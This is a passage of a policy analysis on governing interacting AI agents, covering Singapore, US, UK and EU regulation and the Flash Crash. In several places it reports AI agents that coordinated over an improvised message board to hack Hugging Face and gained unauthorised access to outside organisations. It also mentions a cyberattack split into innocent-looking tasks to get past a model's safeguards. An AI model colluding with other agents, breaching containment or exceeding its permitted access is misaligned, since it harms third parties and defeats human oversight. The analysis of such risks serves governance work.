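Other gaps exist because no one has a reason to provide services that everyone needs. A company can issue identifiers to its own agents, but it has little incentive to issue them to agents it doesn't control, and no widely trusted body does so. Reid and colleagues compare this with Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates that websites use for secure connections. Reputation systems need reliable identities to resist Sybil attacks. They are also harder to build because language models tend to give praise more weight than criticism when they pass on opinions. A stock exchange can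 halt its own trading, but no operator can halt a failure spreading across several platforms, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it tried.

Testing has a similar gap, because a company that doesn't know how its counterparties built their agents can only test its own agent against invented stand-ins. That may be enough to find out what the agent can do, but it is a poor guide to the agent's propensity, meaning what it tends to do in real conditions. Joint tests with the real agents are laborious to arrange in pairs. Twelve shipping companies would need 66 separate arrangements to test every pair of booking agents, whereas with a shared test environment each company would only need to connect once.

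A fair objection is that Let's Encrypt, a non-profit, solved its problem without a law. Companies also build some of the infrastructure, at least for payments. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard introduced a service in Australia in January 2026 that lets shops and banks recognise when an agent is making a purchase. The case for public action is stronger where a service brings in no fees, such as a way to halt several platforms at once.

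The 2026 study makes no policy recommendations. Reid and colleagues come closest when they suggest that a government-funded standards body might be best placed to organise work on agent identity, and note that none has taken this on. They leave it to lawyers and regulators to decide whether existing law covers agents' conduct.

### Singapore's framework and Consensus

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) issued its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. In it, IMDA notes that coordination between agents can lead to unpredictable outcomes and cascading effects. It asks organisations to decide in advance which actions need a person's approval, such as irreversible or high-stakes ones, and to keep checking after launch that an agent works as expected. These measures mostly concern what one organisation does with its own agents.

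Singapore then held a meeting of scientists in May 2026, which led to two documents in July. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists the subjects that more than 100 contributors from 13 countries wanted researchers to study. These include attacking groups of agents in tests to find their weaknesses, and monitoring groups of agents after release to catch coordinated misuse. Staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes and of the EU's AI Office contributed as individuals.

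The companion report on managing agents' risks is closer to guidance. The sixth of its ten principles, *multi-agent stability*, means that a system can withstand failures caused by interaction between agents, such as feedback loops and errors that spread from one agent to another. Developers should set rules for how agents delegate work and share context, and should work out in advance how errors might spread. Deployers should test for behaviour that appears only when agents interact, even if each agent has passed its own tests. Testing across companies that use the same models or tools is listed under "shared responsibilities", so it may not get done.

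"Stability" is also an awkward name for the whole subject because, although it suits problems like a booking system stuck in a loop, a price cartel can be stable. Casper and Mindermann mention collusion when they cite the 2025 report on multi-agent risks, but their definition and practical guidance are about failures that spread or build up. An organisation could therefore follow the sixth principle carefully without ever asking whether its agents were cooperating at somebody else's expense.

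The industry practices cited in support also have limits. Anthropic, for example, caps how many agents can run at once in a session. The cap would contain a single runaway team, but it would not have prevented the contact behind the Hugging Face attack, because those agents came from separate test runs and found one another elsewhere. Casper and Mindermann acknowledge that practice on multi-agent systems is less mature than on most of the other principles.

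| Document | What an organisation should do | Level of recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Reid and colleagues, 2025 report | Look for six kinds of failure among its own agents and test in stages | Analysed |
| Reid and colleagues, 2026 study | Work out which tier it is in, then decide whether to deploy and with which controls | Analysed |
| Solomon, for Australia's National AI Centre | Test its agents together, agree rules with other organisations, and limit what an agent that meets strangers can access | Advised on |
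| IMDA's framework | Choose the actions that need human approval and keep checking agents after launch | Advised on |
| Casper and Mindermann, sixth principle | Set rules for delegation and test for failures that come from interaction | Advised on |

### The American request for information

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, sought public comment in January 2026 through NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which has 24 main questions. One is about which threats affect multi-agent systems but not single agents, another is about whether protective measures work differently in multi-agent systems, and a third covers dealings with other parties, including other agents. None of these three is among the nine questions CAISI listed for respondents with little time.

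The request covers security, which it describes in terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Some interaction risks clearly fit that description, such as malicious instructions that pass from agent to agent or a booking loop that blocks a port's computers. But two agents that keep kettle prices high leak no data, corrupt no records and leave every system running. A respondent worried about collusion would therefore have had to interpret the question more broadly than it was written.

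Several written submissions discussed interaction between agents. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) asked for research and guidance on how multi-agent systems can interact securely, and said that interaction also creates opportunities for defenders. CRA (2026), an association of computing researchers, warned of cascading failures. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, included multi-agent systems among its concerns. *Agent Security RFI*, from the think tank CNAS, treats interaction between agents as a separate factor in their security. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, listed multi-agent dynamics as a threat but warned against overly prescriptive rules.

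These submissions were a small part of the total. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems* reviews more than 80 substantive replies and draws ten lessons from them, none about multi-agent risk. The most common view was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks rather than build a new one. One of the ten lessons does concern agent identity, which interaction across providers depends on heavily. Many replies addressed it, including the OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Campaigners may therefore get part of what they want from people who don't mention multi-agent risk.

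CAISI published a summary of the responses in May, ten weeks after the deadline. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) reported wide agreement that agents bring novel security threats and that worries about security are holding back adoption. Respondents wanted the government to offer guidance on implementation, help organisations share information and promote standards. A summary of this kind can't show which submission changed an official's mind.

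The later work is also hard to credit to the submissions. NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative promotes American leadership in international standards bodies, supports open protocols for agents, and funds research on identity so that people and agents can interact securely with other agents. NIST described that research while still inviting replies to the request, so most of the replies can't have prompted it. NIST also plans a set of security controls for AI systems. Casper and Mindermann expect these to treat multi-agent threats as a separate category, which would be the most direct result so far.

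The clearest use of the submissions was in Singapore. The companion report quotes OpenAI's argument to CAISI that an incident might come from the order and combination of an agent's actions rather than from any single security failure. It also draws on Anthropic's reply about agents that persuade one another or gain undue trust as work passes between them. CAISI had published the replies, so the companies' evidence reached a second government without extra work.

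An official who read only the same companion report would think that Washington had gone further on agent interactions than it had. Casper and Mindermann write that standards bodies and cybersecurity authorities are converging on these interactions as a core risk. Their evidence includes CAISI's request, which they say treats multi-agent threats as a distinct domain. That is a generous description of a few questions that CAISI left off its priority list.

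### British institutes and regulators

The UK AI Security Institute has mainly contributed measurements. Besides running cybersecurity tests, it has studied the programs that connect agents to outside tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Reid and colleagues cite its finding that the share of these programs with signs of AI authorship rose from 6 per cent in early 2025 to 62 per cent a year later. Agents therefore depend more and more on tools that other agents wrote, a form of interaction that message logs would not record. The figure does not measure how often such tools cause harm.

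Britain's competition, communications, data protection and financial regulators have also asked for views, through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). DRCF's *Call for Views* (2025) invited evidence on agents until 6 November 2025 and said that the replies "may inform future thematic work", such as webinars, roundtables and a showcase. The regulators committed to little beyond analysing the replies. Unless they publish a summary, as CAISI did, someone who wrote to them about colluding agents can't tell whether they rejected the point or never discussed it.

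In *The Future of Agentic AI*, a forward-looking paper, the DRCF regulators warn that agents may become "black boxes" and add that this is presumably even more true of multi-agent systems. They mention the point but do not analyse it.

### The foundation's own meetings and memo

The Cooperative AI Foundation has also taken its case to officials in person. The foundation's *Cooperative AI and Governance* describes an early retreat in California that led to calls for tests of several interacting agents and for agent identifiers. In December 2025 the foundation's staff attended the Athens Roundtable, a yearly meeting on AI governance, and hosted a reception for the meeting's speakers at the House of Lords.

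According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI at the Athens Roundtable 2025* (2025), the foundation made two main points at the roundtable. In a discussion of "red lines" (uses and behaviours of AI that everyone would rule out), it made the same argument as the 2025 report, that steps which each look harmless can combine into a danger, and called for monitoring groups of models as well as single ones. In a discussion of serious incidents, it argued that reporting needs coordination because future incidents may escalate through networks of agents. Both discussions were private, and it is not publicly known whether the diplomats and policymakers present adopted either point.

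In early 2026 the foundation and Brookings gathered 40 experts for a workshop at a conference in Paris. The resulting memo appeared in September, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* lists its five areas for action. At the port where shipping companies' agents book berths, they might work like this:

- **Identify.** Every booking agent carries an identifier that shows which company it acts for.
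- **Evaluate.** The companies run their agents together in a copy of the booking system before using them on the real one.
- **Monitor.** The port counts cancellations as they happen and pauses the agents automatically if the number jumps.
- **Report.** A company that sees its agent start to loop tells the others, even if no ship has missed a slot.
- **Incentivise.** An insurer charges less if a company has done all this, or the port makes it a condition of access.

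The first four resemble proposals in the 2025 report. The fifth is the most useful addition, because insurance and purchasing conditions can change a company's costs without a statute. Liability, which the memo also lists, would often require action by a court or legislature.

The memo's chances depend partly on who helped with it. Tabassi and Luis Aranda, a co-author of the OECD's reporting framework for AI incidents, were among those who commented on drafts. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the European standards committee on AI, was among the speakers at an online seminar the foundation held eight days after the memo appeared. All three are well placed to carry wording into official documents. The seminar announcement, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* (2026), still listed who should carry out each action as a subject for discussion.

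### Why good advice can go unfollowed

A company that ignores all this guidance faces no penalty, and in some cases ignoring it makes commercial sense. Suppose 40 shipping companies could test their booking agents together for 50,000 dollars each, and each company that joins prevents 100,000 dollars of delays a year, with the savings spread evenly across all 40. If they all join, each avoids 100,000 dollars of delays and is 50,000 better off. But a company that stays out saves 50,000 dollars and loses only 2,500, its share of the delays it would have prevented. This is true whatever the others do, so if all 40 reason this way, the test never happens.

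A company that tests its own team of agents pays for the test but also keeps the whole benefit. Advice is therefore a reasonable tool for singular governance, where the 2025 Australian report and most of Singapore's practical guidance apply. It is much weaker for agents that interact across organisations, where Reid and colleagues find the largest gaps.

A government can sometimes close the gap without legislating. If a public authority owns the port, it could admit only booking agents that have passed the joint test, and a company that stayed out of the test would lose its berths.

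## Whether the EU AI Act's systemic-risk duties cover interacting agents

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Its rules for these models do not mention collusion, miscoordination or conflict between agents, so such risks count only if they fit the general definition. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the rules, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break them.

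### The definition, the models and the duties

Article 3(65) sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, which runs from a model's developer through the companies that build products on it to the people who use them.

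Risks from interacting agents will often be hard to fit under the Act's definition of systemic risk, which requires a risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Two kettle shops could keep prices high with simple programs that copy each other, and the automated traders in the 2010 Flash Crash were far less capable than a modern language model. A provider could reasonably argue that a harm simple software can also cause doesn't meet this requirement. That argument would not work for the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, because the agents needed advanced hacking skills. The definition therefore fits interaction risks better when the harm depends more on the agents' capabilities.

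Under Article 51, the systemic-risk duties apply to a model if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes when its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, or if the European Commission designates it. The criteria for designation include the model's autonomy and the tools it can use, and the Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* notes that these can be decisive. But the Commission designates individual models, not groups of agents. If thousands of agents built on small models that the Commission had not designated jointly caused a blackout, the developers of those models would have no systemic-risk duties.

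Article 55 requires the provider of a designated or qualifying model to evaluate it, including through adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks and their sources; track and report serious incidents; and protect the model against theft and attack. Campaigners can point to the word "sources", because interaction with other agents may cause a systemic risk without being one itself. The Act's preamble, which guides interpretation but imposes no duties, also mentions the effects of interaction and tool use, and the possibility that one event sets off a chain reaction across a city or an industry.

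### What signatories of the Code must do

Article 55 does not explain what a good assessment looks like. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, describes one approach in its safety and security chapter. Signing the Code is voluntary, but according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list of signatories. Companies that have not signed still have every duty in Article 55, and following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance.

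Under Measure 2.1, a signatory must always include four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. None of them is a multi-agent risk. The signatory must also compile a list of other possible risks, study their nature and sources, and decide which are systemic. For every risk it identifies, it then writes scenarios of how the harm might come about (Measure 2.2).

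The potential sources of systemic risk include interacting agents. Appendix 1.3.2 lists a tendency towards "colluding" with other AI systems (point 9) and towards "mis-coordination or conflict" with them (point 10), and Appendix 1.3.3 adds interactions with other AI (point 12). Signatories have to treat these entries as potential sources, which may give rise to a systemic risk alone or with other factors, but they don't have to conclude that any of them leads to one.

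This matters more for price collusion than for cyberattacks. A signatory has to assess cyberattacks anyway, and it could hardly ignore cooperation between agents after the Hugging Face attack, because it must take account of serious incidents involving similar models. None of the Code's named risks covers price collusion. A provider could list collusion as a threat to economic security, which the Code gives as an example, then decide that it isn't specific to advanced capabilities and assess it no further.

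| Stage | What a signatory must do | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | Look beyond the four named risks and study the sources of each candidate | Any separate multi-agent risk, if it concludes that none qualifies |
| Testing | Test for each identified risk, with tools and software that match the expected use | Tests against other developers' agents |
| Reducing risk | Apply appropriate safeguards | Identifiers, special communication protocols and incident monitoring for agents, which are only examples |
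| Documenting | Explain its assumptions about how others will build the model into products | A statement that it has not tested the model alongside other agents |

Nugteren's brief reads the Code more generously. It says that collusion and miscoordination are propensities "requiring evaluation" and that the Code requires techniques for safe ecosystems of AI agents. But Measure 5.1 introduces those techniques with the words "Examples of safety mitigations are". Measure 3.2 requires tests of a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", and the "and/or" might let a company measure how well its model can hack without measuring how readily it colludes. A company that told the AI Office it had considered these entries and found no systemic risk would probably have followed the text, provided its reasons were good.

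Because testing must match expected use, a company whose product has a lead agent directing several others would have to test that arrangement, at least for the risks it has already identified. The requirement is harder to apply to other parties' agents, because the company can't know which ones its own agents will encounter.

The AI Office could also give interaction more weight without rewriting the Code. When signatories list possible risks, they must take account of relevant information from the AI Office, the Act's scientific panel, and other initiatives the AI Office endorses for this purpose, such as the international network of AI safety institutes. If the panel warned that agents from different providers were destabilising a market, every signatory would have to consider the warning. This may be the most promising route for researchers, since a panel of experts is easier to convince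 than a legislature.

### How interaction entered the Code

Independent experts wrote the Code, releasing three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final text on 10 July 2025. Hammond and colleagues published their report on multi-agent risks in February 2025, between the second and third drafts. The Code's final list of propensities includes the same three failures in nearly the same words, so the report may have influenced it.

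There is no other evidence of influence. The Code does not attribute individual entries to anyone, and safety researchers had worried about AI systems colluding long before 2025. Bengio chaired one of the Code's working groups as well as the International AI Safety Report, but the report's January 2025 edition had no section on interacting agents, so the wording can't have come from there. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, welcomed the Code in August 2025 as the first governance framework to acknowledge multi-agent risks, but did not claim that the foundation had asked for the entries.

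They also expected European standards bodies to write standards that would replace the Code by 2027. If that happens, the three entries could become firmer requirements or disappear.

### Two models and one power market

Suppose thousands of battery owners sell stored electricity through AI agents. Half of the agents run on provider A's model and half on provider B's, and a separate software company built each product. All of the agents follow the sensible rule of keeping some power back whenever the grid runs short, in case their owners need it. For every 100 megawatts of new shortfall, the agents on A's model together hold back 60 megawatts.

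If only A's agents or only B's agents react, a shortfall of 100 megawatts grows by 60, then 36, then about 22, and levels off at 250. If both react, each 100 megawatts of new shortfall produces another 120, so the shortfall keeps growing. After ten rounds it is about 3,200 megawatts, roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors, and part of a city loses power for four hours.

A and B should each have foreseen some of this, if both models count as having systemic risk. The Code's examples include risks to critical infrastructure, so a signatory has to consider them, and its listed sources of risk include other AI systems. Samwald and colleagues also want signatories to consider the software that others may foreseeably build around a model. But A could argue that the blackout falls outside the definition of systemic risk because old-fashioned trading programs might have caused it too.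 The software companies have no duty to foresee anything unless their products count as high-risk under a different part of the Act.

*Testing* would probably miss the problem. If A tests its model in a simulated power market where other traders behave as they do today, the shortfall levels off at 250 megawatts and A passes. Nobody has to test A's and B's agents together. Yet A could have found the fault without B's help by simulating a market in which every battery used A's own model, since that market would also produce 120 megawatts for every 100. Nugteren accepts that no provider can test against every possible partner, and similarly recommends that providers study how their systems behave under competitive pressure and conflicting instructions.

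Under the documentation duty, both providers must give the AI Office a report explaining their assumptions about how others will use the model. In a careful report, A would state that its results hold only if other traders don't react in the same way. The battery companies might never see this condition, because signatories publish only a summary, and only if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

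*Reporting* depends on what each provider notices. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure once it learns that its model was involved, even indirectly. It has ten days for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Lawyers could argue over whether a four-hour blackout is "irreversible". The greater difficulty is that every agent followed its instructions, so A and B may find nothing in their records that looks like an incident.

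If both did report, their reports would at least both go to the AI Office. Each report must include the chain of events and a root-cause analysis, but no required item concerns other companies' AI systems. Staff at the office would have to notice that the two reports described the same incident and then obtain the software companies' logs. The failure-attribution study by Zhang and colleagues suggests that finding the cause would be hard even with complete records.

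### High-risk rules, incident reports and disclosure

The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which are finished products that companies intend for certain sensitive uses. A 2026 package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus postponed most of these rules.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Duties for models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 |
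| High-risk systems in listed uses, such as running the electricity supply | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A system that decides which districts lose power in an emergency would probably be high-risk under the Act, but an agent that trades a household's spare electricity probably would not, because it isn't a safety component of the grid. These trading agents could therefore cause a blackout while remaining in a category with very few duties.

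The Commission addressed part of this problem in May 2026, in draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. Nugteren reports that the guidelines treat several components as one system when they combine to influence a high-risk decision, and that this extends to agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. An electricity company could not escape the rules by splitting its emergency system into a forecasting agent, a ranking agent and a switching agent, and calling each one harmless. But the battery agents belong to different companies and have no joint purpose, so the guidelines would not treat them as one system. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 June.

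For systems that do count as high-risk, Article 72(2) comes closest to a rule on interaction. When providers monitor a system after sale, they must, where relevant, analyse how it interacts with other AI systems. The Act has no procedure for combining different providers' analyses. Under Article 9, providers must also manage reasonably foreseeable risks before sale. Nugteren points out that it will become less convincing for providers to claim an interaction was unforeseeable as products that connect to other agents become normal.

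Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. Under Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, an incident is serious if "an AI system" causes death, serious harm or certain other damage, "directly or indirectly", including by malfunctioning. The OECD's definition covers "one or more" systems, which fits the blackout better. Under the Act, a regulator could still use the phrase "directly or indirectly" to include an agent that was only one of a series of causes.

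Campaigners objected most directly to the draft guidance on Article 73. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) argue that it assumes one system, one event and one cause. The Cooperative AI Foundation, where two of them work, had already made this case in a submission to the Commission's consultation, so there is a record of the request, which is not true for the entries in the Code. The three want the guidance to recognise harm that builds up over many events or arises between systems, and to give users, researchers and whistleblowers a way to report it.

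In one of their examples, a state-linked group carried out a cyberattack by dividing the work into innocent-looking tasks for Anthropic's model Claude. They think the draft guidance would not clearly make such an attack reportable. That may be true of Article 73, but a signatory of the Code must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, however many steps it took. Their example of falsified data spreading through AI systems that control a power grid is stronger, since most of the reporting would fall to the companies that supply those systems. The postponement also gives the Commission more time, because Article 73 will have little practical effect until the high-risk rules apply.

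Article 50 does more for people than for other agents. According to Nugteren, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat an exchange of actions as an interaction, so an agent that fills in forms or makes bookings can fall within the rule. If the provider can't tell whether the agent will interact with a person, the agent must disclose that it is artificial wherever it is likely to do so. Customers would still not learn that several agents from different companies had shaped an offer they received.

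### Whether existing definitions are enough

The European Commission holds that AI agents need no legal category of their own because they usually contain a general-purpose model and count as AI systems, so the rules for models and systems already apply to them. In support, it cites several parts of the Code, including those on interactions with other AI and on techniques for safe ecosystems of agents, but not the two entries on collusion, miscoordination and conflict. It calls its views preliminary and says the AI Office will consider further strategies if necessary. A recent call for tenders on AI safety included a contract for evaluating the safety and security of agents.

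Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in October 2026 that the existing rules were perfectly adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

The Commission is right that the Act applies to agents. Its critics mostly accept this but dispute whether the Act works for agents. Gardhouse and Oueslati, of the think tank The Future Society, point out that the Code acknowledges risks that arise only between agents but doesn't explain how to reduce them or whether model providers are responsible for them. They want the AI Office to clarify both points in guidance. This would be quick, because providers already have the duties and only need to know what those duties require.

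They also question the requirement that people be able to stop a high-risk system, since an agent may have no safe state to return to. For example, stopping all the battery agents at once would leave the batteries selling nothing, which would make the shortage worse.

The Future Society has also suggested adding agents to the list of high-risk uses, which the Commission can extend under Article 7 without a new law. Nugteren discusses a related proposal by Yousefi and colleagues to automatically classify any system above a certain level of autonomy as high-risk. She would also consider whether the agent can act without a new instruction and how sensitive its tools are, because an agent that uses a search engine is far less dangerous than one with access to a bank account.

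An autonomy threshold would require the companies that built the battery agents to manage risks, analyse interactions and report incidents. But it would also burden many makers of harmless products, and each company would still examine only its own agent. Nugteren's other proposals look more useful for the blackout. Some, such as joint tests and agent identifiers, also appear in the 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues. Nugteren adds guidance on joint investigations, with minimum expectations for what companies share and a clear role for the AI Office, and a way for users, researchers and civil society groups to notify the authorities of suspected multi-agent incidents.

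Most of her nine recommendations would work through guidance and technical standards, and she wants pilot projects before detailed rules. That caution seems right while so few cross-provider incidents are on record. She also leaves cartel-like collusion to competition law, so the Act would have fewer problems to solve.

Her proposal for outside notifications has since made some progress. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models. A battery company that noticed odd behaviour could now report it, but it is unclear whether anyone would compare its report with its rivals' reports.

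### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of annual worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Virkkunen told Euractiv that they covered security, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes that providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about Article 55. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU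 droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, connects this remark with the incidents involving OpenAI's agents.

Incident reports showed that companies and regulators can interpret "serious" differently. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but by 18 September it had not formally reported an episode in which, according to outside security researchers, its agents had targeted the software registry RubyGems. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that OpenAI had not reported its agents' use of a German-language website as a message board. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites the Commission as saying that it has. Both accounts could be correct if OpenAI filed that report late.

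The damage in the German website case was modest, and The Next Web notes that nothing was stolen and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, so no obvious reporting deadline applied. The case still matters for multi-agent risk because the agents behind the Hugging Face attack also met on an improvised message board. A duty to report serious harm will tend to miss the stage when agents have started to coordinate but have not yet done damage. Under the Code, signatories use information about near misses in their own risk assessments, and must report patterns of near misses only in connection with a serious incident.

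*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) adds that both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had found insufficient. The investigation concerns the attack on Hugging Face and an incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

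The Commission confirmed the requests in November. Its *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes the events as "loss-of-control incidents". The Commission asked the companies about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed in their risk assessments and security. This description does not mention how the agents found one another, divided the work or pushed one another to continue. The Commission is therefore enforcing the Act in a case where agents interacted, but the public record does not show that it is enforcing the Act against the interaction itself. Nobody has reported a fine or a restriction on a model.

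The Act may not cover these incidents. Lawyers whom Constantin cites think that its research exemption puts testing out of reach. The duties in Article 55 also begin when a provider places a model on the market, and OpenAI has said that an unreleased internal research model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. However, signatories of the Code recognise that they should assess risks during development, before a model reaches the market. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

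If the lawyers are right, the Act would be weakest for agents inside one company's test systems, where the best-documented cases of multi-agent risk come from.

The scientific panel may influence what happens next. The Commission appointed its members in June 2026 in a personal capacity. They contributed questions to the two requests and can alert the AI Office to systemic risks. At their meeting on 23 November, they discussed evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, chemical and nuclear risks, and loss of control, which closely follows the Code's four named risks. Interacting agents were not a separate subject, but the AI Office invited members to propose topics for later work.

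## Financial-market rules for interacting trading algorithms

Financial markets are the clearest case in which harm from interacting automated systems led to binding rules. The rules followed the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share and futures prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, investigated the crash together. Their staff issued preliminary findings that month and a full joint report at the end of September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

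### The Flash Crash

At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about 4.1 billion dollars. An E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' shares, so an investor who owns shares can sell E-minis to protect against a fall. The company used a program that aimed to sell 9 per cent of the contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale was completed.

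This rule is cautious only if trading volume shows how many people want to buy, and on 6 May it didn't. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly and hold little for long, bought some of the contracts and soon resold them, often to one another. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, so the program sells 900. If high-frequency traders then double the volume to 20,000 by trading among themselves, the program sells 1,800, although nobody new wants to buy. According to the joint report, an earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours, while this one took about 20 minutes.

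In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, the fast firms traded over 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. By 2:45:28, outstanding buy orders totalled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the level at the start of the day.

At that moment the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The software guards against chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price down to the next investor's level. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that the exchange paused trading if a chain would move the E-mini by more than six index points, roughly half a per cent. Traders could still submit, change or cancel orders during the pause. An auction then set a new starting price, as it does each morning. Trading resumed at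 2:45:33, and the price steadied and soon began to rise.

Shares had no common pause of this kind. Many firms had programmed their systems to stop trading when prices moved abnormally. This was prudent for each firm, but when they stopped together, few buyers remained and the fall became worse for everyone still trading. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 level. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

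### Disputes about the cause

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, objected to the joint report's attention to the fund's sale. It said the sale was a genuine hedge that made up 1.3 per cent of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9 per cent of volume during the sale. Several traders told reporters that the sale did not cause the crash, according to Euromoney's *Securities trading*.

A sale that makes up a small share of a day's trading can still matter at a bad moment. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell. But the critics have a good point about timing. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts when trading paused and sold the other 40,000 while prices were recovering, so the sale alone can't explain the fall.

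Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every account that traded the main E-mini contract over four days. They found that the fast firms did not change their trading pattern when prices collapsed on the fourth day. In any given second, these firms tended to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell, as they had on the previous three days. The slower intermediaries did change their behaviour. A supervisor who had examined a fast firm's program on 5 May would therefore have seen much the same conduct as on 6 May and had no reason to object to it.

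Other researchers have argued that the usual link between E-minis and a fund tracking the same index broke down. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a London trader, with spoofing, or placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. The CFTC said his orders had contributed to the imbalance on 6 May. He pleaded guilty the following year, but few people think he caused the crash alone.

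### What the rules require

The SEC approved its first new measure, a trial of trading pauses for individual shares, in June 2010, more than three months before the full report. It didn't have to establish the cause first, because a pause works the same way whatever started the fall.

| Rule | How it works | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Price bands for individual shares (US, from 2013) | Most large companies' shares cannot trade more than 5 per cent above or below their average price over the last five minutes. If the price stays stuck at the edge for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes | Interaction |
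| Market-wide circuit breakers (US, revised in 2013) | All share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent in a day, and again at 13 per cent. At 20 per cent it stops until the next day | Interaction |
| Market access rule (US, adopted in 2010) | Before an order reaches an exchange, the broker's software must block it if it exceeds a credit limit or looks like a mistake | One firm's system |
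| Duties on trading firms under MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets (from 2018) | Firms test their algorithms, monitor them as they trade, and keep a "kill switch" that cancels all their outstanding orders | One firm's system |
| Duties on exchanges under MiFID II | Exchanges must be able to halt trading when prices move sharply, and must give firms somewhere to test | Mostly interaction |

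The price bands show how a rule can limit an interaction without anyone understanding it. If a share has averaged 40 dollars over the last five minutes, it can't trade below 38 or above 42. Two programs that keep undercutting each other would have to stop at 38 dollars. The exchange doesn't need to know who owns the programs or what they are trying to do. The older market-wide breakers didn't halt trading in the Flash Crash because they required a fall of 10 per cent, and the Dow Jones index fell by about 9 per cent.

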